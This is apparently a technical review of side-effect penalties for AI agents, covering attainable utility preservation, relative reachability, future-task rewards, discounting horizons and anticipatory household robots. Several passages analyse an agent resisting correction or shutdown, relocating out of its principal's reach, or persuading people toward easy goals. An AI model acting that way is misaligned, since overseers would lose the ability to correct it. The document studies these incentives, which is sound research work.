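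The game has no free weight like β. If *p* is 0.1, the game gives later value 1/9 as much weight as mean reward (0.1 to 0.9). The future task reward with γ = 0.9 gives later tasks a weight of 0.1β before the current one ends, so the two weightings agree when β is about 1.1. Choosing the highest β at which the agent still does its job would give a β of 30 in the kitchen with a hundred possible tasks. In the game, that setting would make sense only if the later tasks were worth about 27 times as much as the omelette.

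### Does the game lead to AUP?

Proposition 3.3 rewrites the solution so that it resembles a side effect penalty. The same prefix policy also maximizes

$$R^{\mathcal M}(s_i)=\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\bar V^*(s_i^{\varnothing})-\bar V^*(s_i)\right)$$

at a discount of (1 − *p*)γ. Here *s_i*^∅ is the initial baseline after *i* steps, and if chance is involved, the formula averages over the possibilities. The mean reward takes the place of AUP's task reward, and *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that the principal reveals the goal at a given step, takes the place of the weight λ.

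In his thesis, Turner reads λ as these odds. The odds go to 0 as *p* goes to 0, not to infinity as he states. An agent should be most cautious when it expects a correction soon, as in the stew example. Turner's reading would let a designer set λ from an estimate of how often people intervene. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* needs no such estimate, because it adjusts the penalty as it runs.

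The resemblance to AUP is limited. The baseline in Proposition 3.3 does not affect what the agent does, because the proof introduces it by subtracting a quantity that is the same for every policy. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, whereas here a gain in later value adds to the reward. An agent with this reward has the same motive to take the sandwich as one with the basic future task reward, unless 𝒟 contains goals for which the person's meal matters.

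The two rewards also penalize damage at different times. Suppose that *p* is 0.2, so the odds are 1/4, and that the stew lowers the later value from 14 to 10 for every possible order. Under Proposition 3.3, the cook receives 1 − 4/4 = 0 per step for the stew and 0.5 for waiting, so it waits. An AUP agent with λ = 1/4 and no scaling term incurs the penalty only once, when it starts the stew. The values of its two actions differ by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the penalty is 0.9. From the next step on, it receives 0.5 more per step than if it had waited, a discounted total of 1.29 at the game's discount of 0.72. It therefore makes the stew, and would wait only if λ exceeded 0.36.

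Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game. They call choosing the baseline and whether to count gains "more of an art than a science".

### Correcting the agent at step 10

The game does provide a way to grade agents, however their designers trained them. Turner and colleagues let an agent act for ten steps, then replaced its goal with one it had never seen and calculated how well it could do from there. For each new goal *R*, the delayed specification score is

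$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\gamma^i R(s_i)+\gamma^{10}V_R^*(s_{10})$$

averaged over whatever chance events affect the agent's states. As printed, the formula counts the reward at step 10 twice, since *V_R*\* already includes it, but this makes little difference to the totals.

The experiments used two small gridworlds. Options is Leike and colleagues' box-pushing test, in which the side effect is pushing the box into a corner. In Damage, a person paces back and forth, and the agent should reach its goal without bumping into them. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and at each step the agent can move in one of four directions or do nothing.

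The plain agent followed the best policy for the task reward, which is given for being on the goal square. The AUP agent learned from the same reward minus a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary goals, with λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.996. Because an agent can stay on the goal square and collect reward until the episode ends, Turner and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ so that it wouldn't outweigh the penalty.

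They graded both agents on three sets of held-out goals. The first had 1,000 random reward functions, which gave every state a number between 0 and 1. The second contained only the intended goal, with 1 for being on the goal square and −2 for the side effect. The third contained the same function with every sign reversed, so that it rewarded the side effect. The paper reports the AUP agent's score minus the plain agent's:

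| Held-out goals | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: average difference | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| Random: median difference | +10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random: share of goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Intended goal | +472 | +495 |
| Reversed goal | −2 | −20 |

The differences of 472 and 495 are far larger than the penalty of 2, apparently because the plain agent is penalized for its side effect at every step, forever. *V_R*\* has no time limit, and a loss of 2 at every step adds up to 2/(1 − 0.996), or 500. Turner and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since they had designed AUP to pass these tests.

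Under the reversed goal, the AUP agent lost only what it would have earned by causing the side effect earlier, because it hadn't caused it by step 10 but still could. In Damage, the loss of 20 matches 2 points for each of ten steps. The plain agent couldn't undo the side effect, so it lost almost 500 on the intended goal. As with the vase, the cautious agent does well because it can still pursue either goal.

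On random goals, AUP had a clear advantage in Options and almost none in Damage. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why. One possible reason is that the person keeps walking whatever the agent does. Avoiding the person leaves more states possible, but the agent has little control over which of them occur. If so, injuring the person barely changes how well the agent can achieve random goals, even though it is the worst outcome in Damage under the intended goal.

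Turner and colleagues also tested AUP without the absolute value in its penalty and got the same behavior and scores. As printed, this variant penalizes the agent for gaining options and rewards it for losing them, which is the opposite of the incentive that Theorem 2.7 supports. The good scores in these two gridworlds therefore don't show that AUP works by preserving options. The experiment also didn't include an agent that maximizes *R′* directly, so it can't show how close AUP comes to the best possible score.

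### What if the agent can find out sooner?

The agent can't learn anything about the true goal before it is told, which excludes most of what people do when they are unsure what somebody wants, such as watching, asking or trying something small. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot updates its belief about the goal after each of the person's actions. The correct update depends on the person's whole policy. For example, someone who reaches for a cup may want the cup, or may want the robot to notice it.

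In the delayed specification game, the principal's silence is no evidence that the agent is behaving well, because when the goal is revealed doesn't depend on the agent's behavior or on the true goal. Outside the game, a principal usually objects sooner if the agent is doing something they dislike, so ten steps without an objection are some evidence that all is well.

Early hints let the agent use its options sooner, so they favor keeping those options open, as a larger *p* does. But hints also rule out some goals, and the agent can then stop protecting anything that only those goals required. For example, a cook who sees that the first customers are vegetarians no longer has to save the beef.

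Allowing for this means the agent again has to plan over changing beliefs. *AssistanceZero* reports that most earlier work on general assistance games used small gridworlds with about ten possible goals or fewer and tasks such as collecting lemons. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400 possible goals, so large problems are no longer ruled out, although an approximate method for them doesn't offer the simple formula of Theorem 2.9.

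### What if the agent can affect the correction?

In the game, the agent's actions don't affect when the goal is revealed. If they did, the agent would want to learn the goal sooner. An agent that knows the goal can still follow any policy it would have followed without knowing it, so on average the information can't reduce its reward. Suppose the cook could ask customers to order early and so raise *p* from 0.05 to 0.2. Its best total would rise from 9.5 to 10.79, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.29 in reward to ask.

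This agrees with an earlier result about shutdown. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to keep its off switch working, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that this requires the agent to have well-calibrated uncertainty and to regard the person's interventions as a sufficiently rational guide to the goal. If the agent is overconfident or the person acts erratically, the reason to defer gets weaker.

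The same conditions apply to the delayed specification game. An agent whose 𝒟 puts nearly all its weight on one goal expects to learn almost nothing from the principal. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may prevent correction to pursue its present objective, or may travel so far that nobody can easily reach it. A remote place could offer many options while making the agent less likely to be told the true goal, and the formula for *R′* would count only the options.

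The agent might also influence what the principal reveals. If it treats the stated goal as the true one, it gains by persuading people to ask for something easy. The game rules this out by fixing *R* at the start.

Other researchers try to make an agent accept correction without relying on its uncertainty about its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to modify any goal that places no value on its own survival so that pursuing it doesn't conflict with accepting updates. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between longer and shorter runs, and so has no reason to resist shutdown even if it is certain of its goal.

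The game's assumption that both players see the whole state also matters here, because a principal who can't see the damage may not know that a correction is needed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to an off-switch game in which the true physical state is hidden from both the person and the agent. In that game, the penalty applies to any first move that permanently removes future options. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* lists the future task method's need for complete observability as a drawback, because without it the agent's uncertainties accumulate until it can no longer calculate the reward properly.

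### What if the answer is incomplete?

The principal in the game reveals a number for every possible state. For a room with 20 objects that can each be whole or broken, that is more than a million numbers. Real corrections are more like "not that one" or "mind the vase", and they leave most of those numbers unstated.

Once the true reward function is revealed, the agent follows the best policy for it and stops protecting its other options. That is correct if the function is complete. If it also fails to mention the vase, the agent will break the vase to save a step. In the iterated game of 2019, a correction could itself contain a mistake, which the designers could then correct. An agent in that game should therefore stay cautious after each correction, whereas an agent in the 2022 model needs to be cautious only until the function is revealed.

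People may also be unable to give a complete answer because they don't have one yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to discover what they like by trying things. The robot sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. The paper found that a person who does better alone doesn't always do better with the robot's help. Performance with the robot depends on how well the person's choices communicate what they have learned. In such a case, the goal isn't revealed all at once, and the principal needs options to stay open as much as the agent does.

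Preferences may also change after the principal has stated them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) models this as a game with many rounds where the preference can differ each time. An agent that commits fully after the first round could do badly in all the others.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection to assistance games. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that some human values may have no common measure, so there may be no true utility function for the agent to discover. An agent that is uncertain which utility function a person has still assumes that they have one. The objection applies to the delayed specification game because that game depends on a hidden *R*. It has less force against future tasks, which require only that people will want something done later. For example, someone who can't rank friendship against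 honesty on a single scale may still ask for flowers in the vase tomorrow.

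## How far ahead must the agent look?

How strongly an agent protects the vase depends on how far ahead it looks. The designer has to decide this in three places:

- how long a later task may take and still count;
- how far into the future the program simulates the delayed consequences of an action;
- how many later tasks it considers.

A method can look far ahead in time while considering few future tasks. For example, with γ = 0.99, the future task reward gives a goal a hundred steps away more than a third of its full value, but it considers only one later task.

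### What a delay costs

A goal *N* steps away is worth γ^*N*. If the robot leaves the room in a state that adds ten steps to a later task, that task loses 65 percent of its value at γ = 0.9 but under 10 percent at γ = 0.99. If the robot makes the task impossible, it loses all its value whatever γ is.

| What the agent does to a later task | Value lost at γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
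| Adds 1 step | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Adds 10 steps | 65% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Adds 50 steps | 99.5% | 39% | 18% |
| Makes it impossible | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At γ = 0.9, the reward is nearly the same whether the robot puts a vase fifty steps out of reach or smashes it. The reward also penalizes ordinary movement. Suppose the vase stands where the robot starts, the later task is to put flowers in it, and the current task takes the robot ten steps away. The walk lowers the value of the later task from 1 to 0.35, and breaking the vase removes only the remaining 0.35. At γ = 0.99, the walk lowers the value by 0.10, and breaking the vase removes the remaining 0.90. At γ = 0.9, a β large enough to protect the vase may therefore keep the robot from setting out.

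A long horizon has the opposite fault of barely penalizing damage that is slow but possible to repair. At γ = 0.999, fifty steps of repair reduce a goal's value by only 5 percent. This matters when carelessness brings a fixed gain, such as an extra coin. If carelessness only saves time, a longer horizon reduces the value of the saved steps and the penalty for repair at about the same rate, so the trade-off stays roughly the same.

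Whatever its value, a discount factor only accounts for how long a repair takes. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the relative reachability paper that a state can be one step away even if reaching it brings a large negative reward. For example, if a robot can replace a broken window in one step by spending the household's budget for the month, the measure treats the window as almost intact. They suggest adding a term for such negative rewards.

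Relative reachability has its own discount factor, γ_r, which the designer can set without changing how the agent discounts its task reward. The future task method uses one γ for both the current task's reward and future tasks. In their experiments with the future task method, Krakovna and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for agents that computed the values exactly and 0.95 for agents that approximated them with a neural network. A ten-step delay reduces a goal's value by about 10 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, so part of any difference between the two kinds of agent may come from the difference in γ.

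### Why 0.996 worked best for AUP

Turner and colleagues tried a range of discount factors for AUP. With low discount factors, AUP penalized movement substantially, because the value of each auxiliary goal depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. In Options, the box-pushing world, the best discount factor was about 0.996.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that the agent can undo any step with one more step and that the auxiliary rewards are never negative. A single step then can't change the value of an auxiliary goal by much more than a fraction 1 − γ, because the agent can always go back with only one step's delay. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, each step deducts up to about 0.07 from the agent's reward at γ = 0.9, but less than 0.003 at γ = 0.996. Over a ten-step walk, the deductions could therefore total 0.7 in the first case and 0.03 in the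 second, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

With a discount factor of 0.996, rewards lose most of their weight only after about 250 steps, but episodes in these worlds lasted at most 20 steps. The auxiliary goals therefore measured what the agent could do over a much longer period than its task would take.

Performance in Options fell again as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of samples the agent needs to learn the auxiliary values. In the textbook procedure that updates every state in turn, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Guaranteeing that the error falls to a hundredth of its starting value takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99, 1,149 at 0.996 and 4,603 at 0.999. The AUP agent learned from 6,000 episodes of its own experience, so the best γ probably reflects the amount of training as well as the layout of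 the world, and a higher γ might have done better with more training.

### Reachability without discounting

When γ_r = 1, only the probability that the agent ever arrives matters. Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability approaches this probability as γ_r approaches 1.

Removing the discount hardly changes the penalty for irreversible damage. In the room with two vases, compared with γ_r = 0.9, the relative reachability penalty rises from 0.475 to 0.5 for breaking one vase and from 0.7 to 0.75 for breaking both. Penalties for reversible changes disappear, so the agent receives no penalty for walking across the room. In the conveyor belt example, the agent also has no reason to put the rescued vase back, as long as the measure counts only losses.

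A γ_r close to 1 doesn't necessarily have the same effect. In the simplified conveyor belt world with three states, the agent pays β(1 − γ_r³)/3 at every step while the rescued vase is whole. If the agent discounts its own rewards by the same factor, keeping the vase whole forever costs a total of

$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\gamma^3)}{3\,(1-\gamma)} = \frac{\beta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)}{3}$$

This total is 0.90β at γ = 0.9 and 0.99β at γ = 0.99. The penalty per step shrinks, but the agent gives weight to more steps, so the total doesn't fall. It falls only if the designer raises γ_r and leaves the agent's own discount factor unchanged. The future task reward avoids this problem because its factor *D* multiplies the reward at each step before the end by 1 − γ, so the total falls from 0.09β to 0.01β.

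Without discounting, the agent has no reason to avoid a mess that it could clean up. A robot could pile all the furniture in the garage without penalty, even if putting it back would take a thousand steps. Repairs that are very unlikely to work quickly also count in full. Suppose each attempt to mend a vase takes one step and succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the agent can try forever, it will succeed eventually, so the reachability of the mended vase is 1. Discounting lowers this to about 0.50 with γ_r = 0.99 and about 0.08 with γ_r = 0.9.

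Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes needs discounting and must combine it with the stepwise baseline to avoid offsetting. They didn't test attainable utility without discounting because of convergence problems. An auxiliary goal that gives reward at every step has infinite total value if later rewards aren't discounted.

### How long must a rollout be?

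The discount factor determines how much a later task counts, but a program can use a high γ and still miss damage that comes late. In the off-switch example, where the agent has two steps to disable the switch, the penalty for disabling it should be 250 at γ = 0.996, but a one-step comparison gives only 1. Turner and colleagues get the 1 by subtracting the value of doing nothing for one step, γ/(1 − γ) or 249, from the value of the disabled switch, 1/(1 − γ) or 250. By the reward they define, the one-step comparison should give 0, since the agent is also on during the step in which it does nothing.

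An inaction rollout restores more or less of the penalty depending on which part of the rollout the program uses. If the program compares the two rollouts at a single time after the deadline, one agent is on and worth 250 and the other is off and worth 0, so the penalty is 250. If it compares them before the deadline, the penalty is still close to 0.

In Krakovna and colleagues' weighted sum, an agent that has disabled the switch is worth 250 throughout. An agent that does nothing is worth 250 only at the start of the rollout, which has a weight of 0.004, so its weighted average is 1 and the penalty is 249.

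In Turner and colleagues' tests, the program simulated inaction up to the ninth time step. They report that the rollout's length didn't affect the results as long as it covered the relevant events. The calculation above shows why, since every comparison after the deadline gives the same 250. The delayed effects in these small worlds all came within a few steps, so the tests can't show how long a rollout must be when harm takes longer to appear.

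### A harm fifty steps away

Suppose an action will cause permanent damage after some delay, and the agent could prevent the damage up to the last moment without giving anything up. Until then, the agent can still achieve everything it could before, so only a rollout reveals the harm. The table shows what share of the full penalty the agent receives when it acts.

| How the program compares the rollouts | Harm after 5 steps | After 50 steps | After 250 steps |
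|---|---|---|---|
| At step 9 only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum with γ = 0.9 | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Sum with γ = 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| Sum with γ = 0.996 | 98% | 82% | 37% |

The weights from step *k* onward add up to γ^*k*, so a harm fifty steps away has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 when γ = 0.9 and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 when γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, an agent would need almost two hundred times the usual β to give that harm the weight of an immediate one.

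The discount also lowers the value of a late task reward. If the reward and the harm are both fifty steps away, they shrink by the same factor and the agent weighs them properly. The danger is greatest when the reward comes soon and the harm comes much later, as when a robot finishes a job in three steps but causes a slow leak that eventually ruins the floor.

Comparing at a single time can also miss temporary harm. If damage appears at step 3 and somebody repairs it at step 8, a comparison at step 9 shows no damage. The sum with γ = 0.9 includes 30 percent of the full penalty, the combined weight of steps 3 through 7.

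In a small deterministic world, the infinite sum is easier to compute than it looks, because doing nothing eventually leads to a state that has already occurred, after which the sequence repeats. With chance events, the program has to average over many possible sequences. Krakovna and colleagues left the stepwise baseline out of their off-switch test because their method of computing the sum assumed a deterministic world.

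The initial baseline needs no rollouts, and its horizon for delayed harm is the length of the current task.

### One later task or many?

Krakovna and colleagues count only one task after the current one. The effect of counting a longer sequence is easiest to see with resources that run out.

Suppose a kitchen has six eggs. A careful cook uses two, a careless cook uses four, and each later task needs two. If only one later task counts, the careless cook does no damage, because the two remaining eggs are enough. If two later tasks count, the careless cook has made one of them impossible. A reward based on a single later task therefore gives the agent a reason to leave enough of a resource for that task, but no reason to leave more.

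The uniform distribution over states partly hides this problem, because using any egg makes some goals unreachable. But those goals require having an exact number of eggs, and the penalty depends little on how many meals somebody will want. The problem returns if the designer replaces those goals with realistic tasks.

Longer sequences also make permanent damage worse relative to a mess. Suppose a quarter of all later tasks need the vase. If the robot leaves the vase in an awkward place, the first task that needs it takes ten extra steps. If the robot breaks the vase, every task that needs it fails. With one later task, the awkward place adds an average of 2.5 steps, and breaking the vase causes an average of a quarter of a task to fail. With twenty later tasks, the awkward place adds about 10 steps, since the vase has to be fetched only once, but breaking it causes an average of five tasks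 to fail. The loss from the mess is four times as large, and the loss from the breakage is twenty times as large. Changing β can't reproduce this, because β multiplies both losses by the same amount.

The future task reward could be extended to several tasks fairly easily. Each of its tasks ends in one exact state, *g_i*, and the next task starts from there. If the sequence stops at the first task that can't be done, the value of *m* later tasks is

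$$U_m(s)=\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)\,\big(1+U_{m-1}(g_i)\big),\qquad U_0=0$$

For *m* = 1, this is the average in the original reward. For longer sequences, a goal gets more weight if the agent can do more after reaching it.

Suppose a vase is either whole or broken, both states are equally likely goals, breaking it takes one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With one later task, a whole vase is worth 0.95 and a broken one 0.5, or 53 percent as much. With two later tasks, the values are 1.65 and 0.75, or 45 percent as much. As the number of tasks grows, the percentage approaches 36.

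Long task sequences matter most for things that nobody can replace. Running out of food, for example, matters less in the restaurant simulated in *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026). One robot's tasks there include restocking, so an empty pasta box delays the robots but doesn't end the cooking.

### Robots that plan for the next task

Researchers in robotics have worked on task sequences mainly to save time. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, considered a household robot that receives tasks one at a time and doesn't know which will come next. They wrote down the total cost of the whole sequence, judged it too hard to reason about, and planned for the current task and one more. The robot chooses the final state *g* that minimizes

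$$C(s_0,g)+\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,C_{\tau'}(g)$$

among the states that complete its current task. The first term is the cost of getting from the present state to *g*. The second is the expected cost of the next task, τ′, starting from *g*. For example, a robot clearing the dining table can put a plate on the desk, which is quicker, or in the sink, where a later task will need it. The sum has no weight like β, because both terms are costs in the same units.

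Dhakal and colleagues tested planning for one later task with simulated blocks in 32 environments, each with 100 sequences of ten tasks. A neural network estimated the expected cost of the next task. Planning this way reduced the average cost per task by 5 percent, from 827.8 to 785.1. The cost also fell during a sequence, as the robot gradually put the blocks in more convenient places. Looking one task ahead can therefore produce benefits that accumulate, since a convenient state for the next task is often convenient for the tasks after it.

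*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) applied the same rule to larger worlds. The rule reduced costs by about 5 percent over sequences of 20 tasks in simulated homes and by 31.5 percent over sequences of 40 tasks in a restaurant. The 2026 study by Talukder and colleagues added up the expected cost of the next task for each robot sharing a space. Costs were 10.4 percent lower in a home and 20.5 percent lower in a restaurant than with robots that ignored later tasks. Even robots that ignored later tasks tended to leave the homes in better order over time, because the objects had started in fairly random places.

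These studies give good evidence that looking one task ahead is better than not looking ahead. They don't show how much a robot would gain by looking two or ten tasks ahead, and Talukder and colleagues say that exact planning over whole sequences was too hard to include as a comparison. The side effects in these tests were mostly clutter. Dhakal and colleagues chose only achievable tasks, and in the 2026 restaurant test a robot could ask another for help, with a fixed penalty of 100 seconds. The tests therefore provide little evidence about permanent losses, where considering longer sequences should matter most.

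Other systems predict particular tasks. *Anticipate & Act* (2025) uses a language model to predict upcoming tasks and a conventional planner to find actions that achieve them together. This approach took 31 percent less time than a system that ignored upcoming tasks. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts the next four tasks, but the planner combines only the first of them with the current task and looks at most 60 steps ahead.

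An agent that plans for a predicted task does not necessarily keep its options open for other tasks. A robot that expects a request for coffee may put the kettle within reach but block the cupboard with it. This risk grows with the length of the predicted sequence. If each of four predictions has an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 13 percent.

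### The cost of looking further

With 25 possible tasks, there are about 10¹⁴ sequences of ten. A robot also has many ways to complete each task, and Talukder and colleagues note that the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of objects. Their 2024 program samples a few of these plans by adding an extra condition to the task, such as leaving a nearby bowl in the sink, and running a standard planner. It then keeps the plan with the lowest combined cost.

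Considering even one later task takes a lot of computation. In one of the 2026 restaurant tests, planning took 0.1 seconds per task if the robots ignored later tasks, 30 seconds if a neural network estimated the cost of the next one, and 173 seconds if the program calculated that cost exactly. The average task cost was 283 seconds with either the estimate or the exact calculation. Talukder and colleagues report that, over all four tests of this kind, planning was seven times faster with the estimates than with exact calculation.

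Looking further also requires a better model of the world. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake. The chance that a whole rollout is correct is then 91 percent for nine steps, 61 percent for 50, and 8 percent for 250. The weights for γ = 0.99 fall at the same rate, so that discount factor would weight each predicted state by the chance that the prediction is still right. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models, so their results don't include this kind of error.

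An agent that looks ahead also has a reason to act when nobody has asked it to. Dhakal and colleagues let their robot rearrange the blocks before its first task, which raised the saving from 5 to 11 percent. In the 2024 homes, the same kind of preparation raised the saving from about 5 to over 40 percent. If the baseline policy is to do nothing, this preparation counts as interference. A household may welcome tidier shelves, but the robot would get the same saving by moving things that people had deliberately placed.

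### When the baseline drifts away

A baseline prevents that kind of interference, but the actual world differs more from the initial baseline the longer the agent works. The tests by Turner and colleagues were too short to show the effect of this over months.

Suppose a household robot waters a plant every week. In the idle world, the plant died in the first month. The reference agent can't do any task that needs a living plant, so the robot gets no auxiliary reward for being able to do those tasks. When its next task is to dust the shelves, the auxiliary reward gives it no reason to avoid knocking the plant over.

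The same happens to everything that only the robot's work has kept in order. If the idle world loses 5 percent of its remaining achievable tasks each month, 54 percent are left after a year and 5 percent after five years, so the robot loses less and less by causing damage.

The robot may also undo finished work. Suppose the principal asks it to carry a piano upstairs in March and to paint the hall in June. If the baseline still starts in March, the piano is downstairs in the world where the robot did nothing, and the robot can increase its auxiliary reward by carrying it back down. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to prevent this offsetting, but by June the reward for moving the piano no longer applies.

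If the program restarts the baseline at the beginning of each task, the plant is alive and the piano is upstairs in the new baseline. But the new baseline also includes any damage from earlier tasks. If the robot left a bath running that overflows only during the next task, the flood is part of the baseline too. To catch this, the program would need to run an inaction rollout before each restart, long enough for the bath to overflow.

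## Which future tasks should count, and whose?

The designer of a future task reward must choose the task distribution *F* and decide whose ability to do those tasks the program calculates. Krakovna and colleagues made every state an equally likely goal and calculated the agent's own ability. These choices are convenient because they require no information about people, but they can leave things that people value unprotected.

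### Where the tasks come from

A uniform distribution over goal states needs only a description of the world. AUP draws its auxiliary reward functions at random. Krakovna and colleagues suggest future work on learning *F* from human feedback, for example by asking people to compare outcomes and fitting the weights to their answers. Researchers in household robotics use lists of chores.

In their paper on the delayed specification game, Turner and colleagues concede that the distribution over true goals is hard to specify. They think existing side effect methods are reasonably insensitive to this distribution and hope further theory will clarify the point. If they are right, a designer can pick almost any broad distribution. AUP's success with random goals is the main evidence for this view.

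### Why random goals can protect something nobody listed

The auxiliary goals in AUP's tests contained no instruction to keep the box out of the corner or to avoid bumping into the person. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if the values of different goals were unrelated, they would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough in their gridworld tests. They take this as evidence that the values are correlated, so an agent that stays able to pursue one goal usually stays able to pursue others.

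A random goal can protect the unlisted one without resembling it. Each random goal gives every state a different reward, so one state is best for that goal. If pushing the box into the corner puts half of all states out of reach, each goal has an even chance of losing its best state, and the chance that all five keep theirs is only 1 in 32.

Five random goals are much less likely to detect narrower damage. If an action makes one state in a hundred unreachable, the chance that at least one goal loses its highest-reward state is about 5 percent with five goals and 26 percent with thirty, AUP's default. The result therefore shows that a few random goals can detect damage that makes a large part of a small world unreachable.

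### The museum, tested

In the museum objection, a reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues argued that a reversibility reward would protect the statues more easily than future tasks would. A uniform distribution over future tasks covers every statue, but how much it protects them depends heavily on the kind of goal. If a goal's best state becomes unreachable, another state may satisfy it nearly as well.

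Suppose a museum has ten statues, each either whole or broken, which gives 1,024 combinations. This example ignores the robot's position and how long anything takes. The table shows how much the average value of later goals falls when the robot breaks the first, fifth and tenth statue.

| Later goals | First statue | Fifth statue | Tenth statue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the starting state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
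| Reach one combination, all equally likely | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Random reward for each combination | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.167 |
| Random reward for each statue | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The third row is the kind of goal that AUP's tests used. An agent that can reach *k* combinations will choose the one with the highest reward, and the highest of *k* random numbers between 0 and 1 is on average *k*/(*k* + 1). This is 0.999 for 1,024 combinations and 0.998 for 512, so breaking the first statue barely lowers the reward the agent can expect. With AUP's default settings, the penalty for breaking it would be less than 0.001, while a single extra step on the way to the goal reduces the agent's reward by about 0.004, so the agent would break the statue to save a step.

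In the last row, each goal scores the ten statues separately and adds up the scores. Every statue has one random score between 0 and 0.1 for being whole and another for being broken. The loss is then the same for every statue, however many the robot has already broken.

The reviewer was wrong about reversibility, which stops protecting the remaining statues once the robot breaks one. But the table also suggests that the distribution of future tasks matters. The statues are protected equally only if someone describes the world as a collection of statues, and even then a plaster copy gets as much protection as an original.

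### Tasks that people actually request

A designer could avoid these artificial goals by using realistic tasks. The robots that plan for one later task do this, although they don't learn from experience which tasks are likely. Dhakal and colleagues wrote 20 to 25 tasks by hand for each block environment and made them all equally likely. Their neural network learned only how much effort the next task would take on average, from about 50,000 example states. In the home-scale version, Talukder and colleagues took 50 to 200 tasks for each home from ALFRED, a dataset of household chores. They assumed the robot had direct access to the task distribution during training.

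If the future tasks are realistic, the robot has a reason to preserve only what somebody will ask it to use. In the block environments, no task involved the white blocks. One robot that ignored later tasks put a white block in the blue region, then had to move it because the next task was to put a different block there. Planning ahead gave the robot a reason to keep the white block out of the way, but not to keep it intact. If the robot could have crushed the block, doing so would have made later tasks easier on average, since the block could no longer get in the way.

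The museum objection is therefore much stronger against a realistic distribution of future tasks than against a uniform one. A museum robot sweeps floors and carries chairs, and nobody asks it to do anything with the statues, so a distribution based on its past tasks would give no weight to tasks that involve them.

Records also miss rare tasks. A task that accounts for one request in 500 has a 67 percent chance of not appearing among 200 recorded requests. Some rare tasks are important, such as fetching the fire extinguisher. A designer could reserve part of the distribution for goals that nobody has requested. If the designer gave a fifth of the weight to the 1,024 combinations of statues, breaking the first statue would reduce the average value by 0.1, though each later breakage would still reduce it by less than the one before.

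Turner and colleagues suggest a compromise between random and realistic goals. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make things with factory equipment. When they later gave it a more ambitious job, they would keep what it had learned about the earlier goals and use those goals as its auxiliary goals. The agent would then receive a penalty for breaking vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment, without anyone listing each kind of damage. The proposal was speculative, and the agent would still have no reason to protect anything its training left out.

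### Whose ability does the formula measure?

The statues matter because visitors want to look at them, and a robot can't do that for them. If the principal can't delegate a task to the agent, or the agent won't do it when asked, then the agent's ability to complete the task doesn't represent what the principal could achieve.

The second condition can fail when an agent keeps its own options open by avoiding correction, the risk that Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their model. Suppose a robot can do 80 percent of all possible later tasks and its principal can redirect it 95 percent of the time. The principal can get 76 percent of the tasks done. If the robot moves to a distant workshop with better tools, it can do 90 percent of the tasks, but the principal can redirect it only half the time and so can get only 45 percent done.

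A baseline can remove the reward for the robot's gain, but it doesn't penalize the principal's loss, because the program never calculates what the principal can do.

### Rewarding the agent for other people's prospects

Alamdari and colleagues replace the agent's own future value with the future value of others. They imagine a robot in a kitchen that university students share. The robot acts alone, and the students use the kitchen after it has finished. The robot can't control them or pay them to cooperate, so it treats their behavior as a fixed part of the world.

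Let *r*₁ be the robot's own task reward. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the new reward is

$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues}\\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, G(s') & \text{if the task ends in } s' \end{cases}$$

The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call "caring coefficients", determine how much the robot's own reward and other people's prospects count. To calculate *G*, which summarizes those prospects, the program needs a set of possible value functions *V*, each with a probability *P*(*V*). Different value functions can belong to different people or be different guesses about the same person.

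Alamdari and colleagues define *G* in three ways:

- **Average:** $G(s')=\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$
- **Worst case:** $G(s')=\min_V V(s')$, taken over all value functions with a probability above 0
- **Only losses:** $G(s')=\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$

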